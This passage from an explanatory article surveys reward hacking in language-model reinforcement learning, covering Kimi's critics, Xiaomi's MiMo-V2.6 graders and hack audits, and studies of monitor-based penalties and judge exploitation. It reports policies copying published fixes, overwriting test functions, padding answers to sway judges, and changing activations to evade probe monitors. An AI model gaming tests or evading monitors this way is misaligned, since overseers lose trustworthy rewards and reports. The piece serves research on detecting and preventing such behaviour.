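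The user votes are the best evidence that K2 wasn't badly hacking its critic. People who asked for an essay and received an invented rule instead would presumably have voted against K2. The Arena-Hard score is weaker evidence, because manipulative Llama policies scored even higher in creative writing.

However, all three results also reflect K2's pretraining, its fine-tuning and the rest of its reinforcement learning. Moonshot reports no run in which the critic stayed frozen, no measurement of the critic's accuracy on open-ended answers before and after the updates, and no comparison of the critic's rewards with an outside judge's scores during training. The claim that skill at judging transfers from checkable to uncheckable tasks therefore remains untested. A simple test would be to train one policy with an updated critic and another with a frozen one, then have people compare the two policies'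 essays and reports without knowing which policy wrote them.

### Later Kimi models

Moonshot extended the approach in its next major release. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes *generative reward models*, language models that write an evaluation instead of only producing a number. These models grade qualities such as helpfulness, appropriate detail and visual appeal. Moonshot used them in addition to programmatic checks for chat, coding and search agents, and for agents that create things such as documents. On many of these tasks, K2 had relied mainly on checks.

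To reduce reward hacking, Moonshot used several alternative rubrics suited to different kinds of task. This should make it harder for a policy to exploit the wording of any one rubric, but a weakness in the model that applies them could still affect every score. The description of the reward models doesn't mention updating them with results from checkable tasks, so it is unclear whether Moonshot kept that part of K2's method. The report also includes no test of how well the alternative rubrics prevented hacking.

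For some visual puzzles, Moonshot used the older Kimi K2 to judge K2.5's answers. A developer that releases models every few months always has a recent one to use as a judge, but the new policy is likely to become more capable than that judge during training.

*Kimi K3* (2026), which introduced a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in July, again lists reinforcement learning on general tasks among the highlights of its training. Moonshot evidently still trains its models on tasks that need some reward beyond a programmatic check.

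## Checks, an agentic grader and audits in a production run: MiMo-V2.6

Moonshot reports little about how reliable its judges remained during training. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi gives more detail in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on two models, Pro (1.02 trillion parameters) and Flash (310 billion). Xiaomi combined programmatic checks with a grader that can run code, and searched for reward hacking before and during training. It found few hacks, but that count relies on its own detectors.

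### 25,000 rollouts per step

In each training step, the policy attempts 1,568 tasks 16 times each, which makes 25,088 rollouts. Reinforcement learning for Pro cost $2.6 million. Grading took 12.7 percent of that, or about $330,000, and the rest was split almost equally between generating rollouts and updating the model.

About two thirds of the tasks involve coding. For office work, Xiaomi uses rubrics, with code checking some items and a language model checking others. For website design, judges grade the finished pages and compare those from the same group. For security tasks, a program checks whether the policy has triggered the right bug. Xiaomi rejected a language-model judge for these tasks because its verdicts on the same answer varied from run to run.

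At this scale, the policy produces even rare tricks regularly. A trick that appears in 1 of 10,000 rollouts will turn up about 2.5 times per step, compared with once every 39 steps at the 256 answers per step that Lyu and colleagues used. Each rollout has less influence on a larger update, but the policy still has many more chances to find a trick.

### Ranking solutions that pass the tests

Coding tasks have unit tests, but a solution can pass them and still be poor. Xiaomi adds a grader in two ways. For some tasks with high pass rates, an agent studies earlier attempts and writes rubrics in advance. A grader then scores each new rollout:

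reward = test result (0 or 1) × solution score × behavior score

The behavior score covers how the policy worked, such as whether it checked its changes. A rollout that fails the tests gets no reward, however good it looks. But if every rollout in a group passes, the differences in reward come entirely from the grader, as in the sales-report example.

For the other coding tasks, Xiaomi keeps only groups in which some rollouts pass and others fail. The grader sees all the rollouts in a group together, with the code, the test results and a record of each attempt, and it can run further tests. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains how the grader's ranking changes the advantages. The grader scores the passing solutions on five criteria, including the choice of approach and whether the changes stay within the task.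 Each passing solution then gets a quality factor *f*, from 1 for the best down to 0.2 for those with major defects.

The starting advantage is the reward minus the group mean, without division by the standard deviation. For passing rollouts, the new advantage is

new advantage = λ × *f* × old advantage

where λ is chosen so that the passing rollouts' advantages add up to the same total as before. Here is an invented group of eight, with the factors Xiaomi used for Flash:

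| Rollout | Tests | Grader's finding | *f* | Advantage from tests alone | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | best solution | 1 | +0.38 | +0.68 |
| B | pass | strong | 0.9 | +0.38 | +0.61 |
| C | pass | intermediate | 0.85 | +0.38 | +0.58 |
| D | pass | workaround that suits only the tests | 0.2 | +0.38 | +0.14 |
| E | pass | copied a published fix | none | +0.38 | −0.50 |
| F, G, H | fail | not ranked | none | −0.63 | −0.50 |

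Rollout E is a confirmed hack, so its reward becomes 0 and the group mean falls from 0.625 to 0.5. The four remaining passes each start with an advantage of 0.5. Their factors add up to 2.95, so λ is 4 ÷ 2.95, or 1.36.

Without λ, the grader would shrink the positive advantages but leave the negative ones unchanged. In a Flash run without this correction, the policy's outputs became longer and more random. At step 28, the policy solved 56.2 percent of tasks on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, compared with 62.2 percent with the correction.

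Rollout D still has a positive advantage, so training reinforces its workaround, though less than it reinforces the better solutions. Xiaomi also caps λ at 1.5 for Flash and then subtracts the group mean again. If D were the only rollout to pass, the cap would lower its advantage from 0.88 to 0.34.

Grading helped in a controlled comparison. When Dong and colleagues trained Flash on coding with test results alone, its DeepSWE score fell from 58.5 percent at step 20 to 50.2 percent at step 28, and they stopped the run. With the grader, the score reached 63.4 percent at step 44. DeepSWE scores solutions with tests, so this gain doesn't depend on the grader's own scores. Claude Opus 5 also rated solutions from the policy trained with the grader higher, at 4.03 out of 5 against 3.70, but it used the same five criteria as the grader.

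### A grader with the policy's starting weights

The grader was probably frozen, though *MiMo-V2.6* doesn't say so. According to Dong and colleagues, the grader for both models was Pro as it was before reinforcement learning, and neither paper mentions updating it. *MiMo-V2.6* uses the word "frozen" only for the router, the part of the network that chooses which other parts process each token.

Pro therefore began training with a grader of equal ability. The grader's advantage was that it saw 16 attempts and their test results together and could run code. Pro then improved from 58.4 to 72.6 percent on DeepSWE, while a frozen grader would not have improved. Xiaomi doesn't report the grader's accuracy at the start or end of training. An earlier version of the grader used Claude Opus 5, but it took about 2,000 seconds per group, compared with 600 for Xiaomi's own model.

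### Defenses before and during training

In Xiaomi's early experiments, the policy often looked up existing solutions. For example, when its task was to fix a bug in pytest, a testing tool, it installed a newer version and read the code that contained the fix.

As a first defense, Xiaomi removes such opportunities before training. It deletes leftover solutions, build logs and later versions of the code, and blocks network access to published fixes. A "hack agent" then tries known exploits and searches for new ones. It found many exploits that Xiaomi hadn't seen in training. Xiaomi repeated the cleanup and the search until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

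Xiaomi also looks for tests that accept wrong solutions. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and an auditor compares its own assessment of every solution with the test result. If a passing solution looks wrong to the auditor, the tests may be incomplete.

During training, Xiaomi regularly audits recorded rollouts for new shortcuts and uses the findings to clean up the environments further. These audits happen offline, so they don't change the rewards the policy has already received.

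The grader provides the third defense. If it confirms that a passing solution depends on a leaked or external answer, the rollout has its reward set to zero before the advantages are calculated. With this rule in place, confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of rollouts throughout training for both models.

### Hacks missing from the count

The 2 percent figure covers only hacks that Xiaomi's system confirmed. Suppose 2 percent of rollouts are hacks early in a run and the detector catches 90 percent of them. Later, 18 percent are hacks, but the detector catches only 10 percent of them because the policy has learned to hide them. The confirmed rate would be 1.8 percent of rollouts in both cases.

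Zero reward makes this pattern more likely, because it discourages only the hacks that the grader catches, while the others still earn full reward. A low count of detected hacks could therefore mean that the policy has stopped hacking or that it has switched to hacks the grader misses.

The definition is also narrow. Xiaomi describes giving zero reward only for copied answers, so workarounds like rollout D's don't count. Solutions that merely persuade the grader to rank them too highly don't count either, although this is the kind of hacking that most threatens a judge.

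Detection rates in *Terminal Wrench* (2026), which presents a collection of tasks that agents can hack, suggest that a count of hacks can miss many of them. The paper tested GPT-5.4 as a monitor at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest attempts. The monitor caught 82 percent of hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning, but 44 percent when it could read only the actions and their results. If 4 percent of rollouts were hacks, it would catch hacks in 3.3 percent of rollouts with the reasoning and 1.8 percent without it.

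*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six inexpensive models detect hacks in transcripts from several sources. The best two were right more than 93 percent of the time overall. But the share of hacks caught by the four strongest models with complete results was 25 to 28 percentage points lower in long records of tool use than in the other transcripts. The long records also differed in the kinds of hack and how people had labeled them, so length may not be the cause. Xiaomi's grader is larger and can run code, which may make it more accurate, but Xiaomi doesn't report its detection rate.

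A random sample of the rollouts that the grader passed would give better evidence. Suppose experts carefully check 300 of them and find no hacks. If 1 percent of all passed rollouts were hacks, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the experts could be fairly confident that the true share was below 1 percent. Checking only the rollouts that the grader flagged would give them no evidence about the hacks it missed.

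### What happens when training penalizes detected hacks

When an audit finds hacking, the obvious response is to penalize it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this on a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. The policy learned to write programs, but it could also pass the tests by replacing the function that ran them. Without a monitor, it learned to cheat in all ten runs.

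A passing program earned 3.5 points, and a wrong one that compiled earned 0.5. A penalty of 3 points therefore left a detected hack with the same reward as an ordinary failure, much like Xiaomi's zero reward. If the monitor catches 90 percent of hacks, a hack earns on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points

Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earned about 1.25 points on average, because the policy solved roughly 35 percent of the problems. At this detection rate, honest attempts earn more than hacking. But if the policy learns to evade the monitor and the rate falls below 75 percent, hacking earns more. Honest attempts earn less on harder problems, so the monitor has to catch a larger share of hacks to keep hacking from earning more.

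The policy did learn to evade real monitors, both a large Qwen3 judge and a *probe* (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations). Most runs with either monitor still ended in hacking. Against the judge, the policy added text that made its hacks look legitimate. It added explanations after the code in 29 percent of hacks and printed labeled test cases in 21 percent, compared with 5 percent for each without the judge. Against the probe, the policy first found hacks that the probe already missed, then changed its internal activations so that the probe missed more.

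Accuracy before training didn't predict which monitors would work. Simulated monitors that made random errors, with 70 or 90 percent accuracy, did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The policy can't learn to exploit random errors. Among four real judges with similar accuracy before training, the more capable ones tended to hold up better.

The tricks also fooled judges that had no part in training. In three runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30 to 34 percent. These judges came from different developers, so using a judge from another developer gave only limited protection.

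Larger penalties suppressed hacking more often but also increased the policy's incentive to satisfy the monitor. With the heaviest penalty, 40 percent of runs ended with a policy that wrote only wrong answers. A gentler option is *screening*, which drops flagged rollouts from the update. Screening with the probe stopped the policy from changing its activations, though in some runs the policy still found hacks that the probe missed. Screening didn't help when the judge was the monitor.

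Wong and colleagues got better results by combining a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems. In a biography-writing task, where the policy had learned to invent facts, this combination reduced hacking by 86 percentage points, while the original judge hadn't reduced it at all. They still think monitoring can't replace careful design of the training environment, a view that supports Xiaomi's decision to search for exploits first.

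### Correcting the reward with a sample of audits

A penalty can also make good answers less likely, because the same model weights produce every answer. If a hack and a correct solution share a style, pushing the policy away from the hack may also push it away from the correct solution.

Moya and colleagues designed a correction to avoid this. It assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so

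correct answers = accepted answers − accepted wrong answers

An audit shows which of the accepted answers it examines are wrong. The correction first calculates the change in the model's weights that would make those wrong answers less common, then removes the part of that change that would raise or lower the total number of accepted answers. If the total doesn't change, any fall in accepted wrong answers must come with an equal rise in accepted correct ones.

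They tested the method on a half-billion-parameter model that had to replace a series of digits. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer that ended in the right two digits. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2 percent, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2 percent.

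The experiment was an easy case because there was one obvious trick, every audit was right, and the model had already learned to produce correct answers as well as hacks. The mathematical guarantee assumes ideal updates and audits that cover all the hacks. The experiment shows that partial coverage can be enough, but audits of a random sample must still include enough hacks to give a reliable direction.

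In a run like Xiaomi's, if half the rollouts in a step passed, auditing a quarter of those with this method would mean about 3,100 audits per step. Experts couldn't read that many, and an automated auditor could have blind spots of its own. A much smaller sample may still help estimate how many hacks the grader misses, even if it is too small to correct every update.

### Which grading errors cause divergence

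Trainers can't fix every error an audit finds, so they need to know which ones matter. Arunkumar and colleagues could test this because a program scored every explanation exactly, while the policy trained on a flawed verifier's scores. The true score was 0.73 before training. The table shows the scores after training, with a range where there were two runs.

| Verifier | Verifier's score | True score | Result |
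|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.89–0.93 | 0.84–0.91 | improved |
| Ignores irrelevant facts | 0.99–1.00 | 0.64–0.67 | diverged |
| Rewards only coverage of relevant facts | 1.00 | 0.69 | diverged |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 1.00 | 0.71 | stalled |
| Misreads each fact at random 15% of the time | 0.35–0.52 | 0.65–0.68 | got worse |
| Uses an outdated set of access rules | 0.46–0.62 | 0.84–0.88 | no measurable harm |
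| Language-model judge | 1.00 | 0.87 | no measurable harm |

The verifier's scores come from a small sample taken during training, and the true scores come from a larger test run afterward, so small differences between the two columns mean little.

The policy exploited the two verifiers that let it gain by citing more facts. The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every answer full marks. The policy had nothing to learn from it in 137 of 150 steps, and the explanations didn't improve. Random errors also did damage, but only a little at a rate of 5 percent.

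The outdated verifier scored answers much lower than they deserved, so its scores looked alarming even while the policy was improving. But it mostly ranked the answers correctly, which is what GRPO needs. The language-model judge gave full marks at the end, as did the hacked verifiers, but the policy it trained was about as good as those trained on exact scores.

An auditor should therefore look first for errors that rank worse answers above better ones, especially if the policy can exploit them by adding something to its answers. These results come from small models on one kind of task, but the four patterns appeared again in a second implementation.

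### A held-out test with the same judge

An audit can also fail because it relies on the same judge as training. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) found an example while comparing 16 training runs, one for each pairing of four models with four task mixtures. In one run, a 4B Qwen3 policy trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o set the reward by comparing the policy's answers with the correct ones.

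Near step 400, the policy's score on SimpleQA, which GPT-4o also graded, began to climb from about 5 to 95 percent. The policy had never trained on SimpleQA's questions, so the jump could have been mistaken for a breakthrough.

Su then used a simple text check to see whether the model's answers contained the correct one. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3 percent of the answers, but only 6.7 percent passed the text check, compared with 8.0 percent for the untrained model. Su doesn't explain why GPT-4o's acceptance rate was so much lower on this sample than on the training curve. The policy had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections labeled "Key context".

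Grading the same answers five more times didn't reveal the problem, because GPT-4o accepted between 32 and 34 percent each time. Its errors were therefore mostly bias rather than noise. Su also had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to other models' answers, which usually raised their scores by 7 to 13 points. That suggests GPT-4o favors such formatting, but it may also have corrected some answers while rewriting them.

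Su switched to a shorter grading prompt, which has the judge check only whether the two answers mean the same, and has seen no hacking since. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only one run in 16 went wrong with the old prompt. The new judge also grades both training and evaluation, so a policy that fools it would again raise both scores.

Testing the policy on new questions can reveal whether it has memorized the training tasks, but a different scorer is needed to detect whether it has fooled the judge. Trainers should therefore regularly score a sample of answers, including ones the training system marks as clean, using evidence that doesn't come from the training judge, such as known answers, new tests or expert review. Adding another language model can help, but the judges in Wong and colleagues' experiment and the fooled reference judge at Meta and Yale show that it isn't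 enough. Between expert reviews, trainers can track the exploitation rate or the self-internalization gap, but neither replaces checking the answers.
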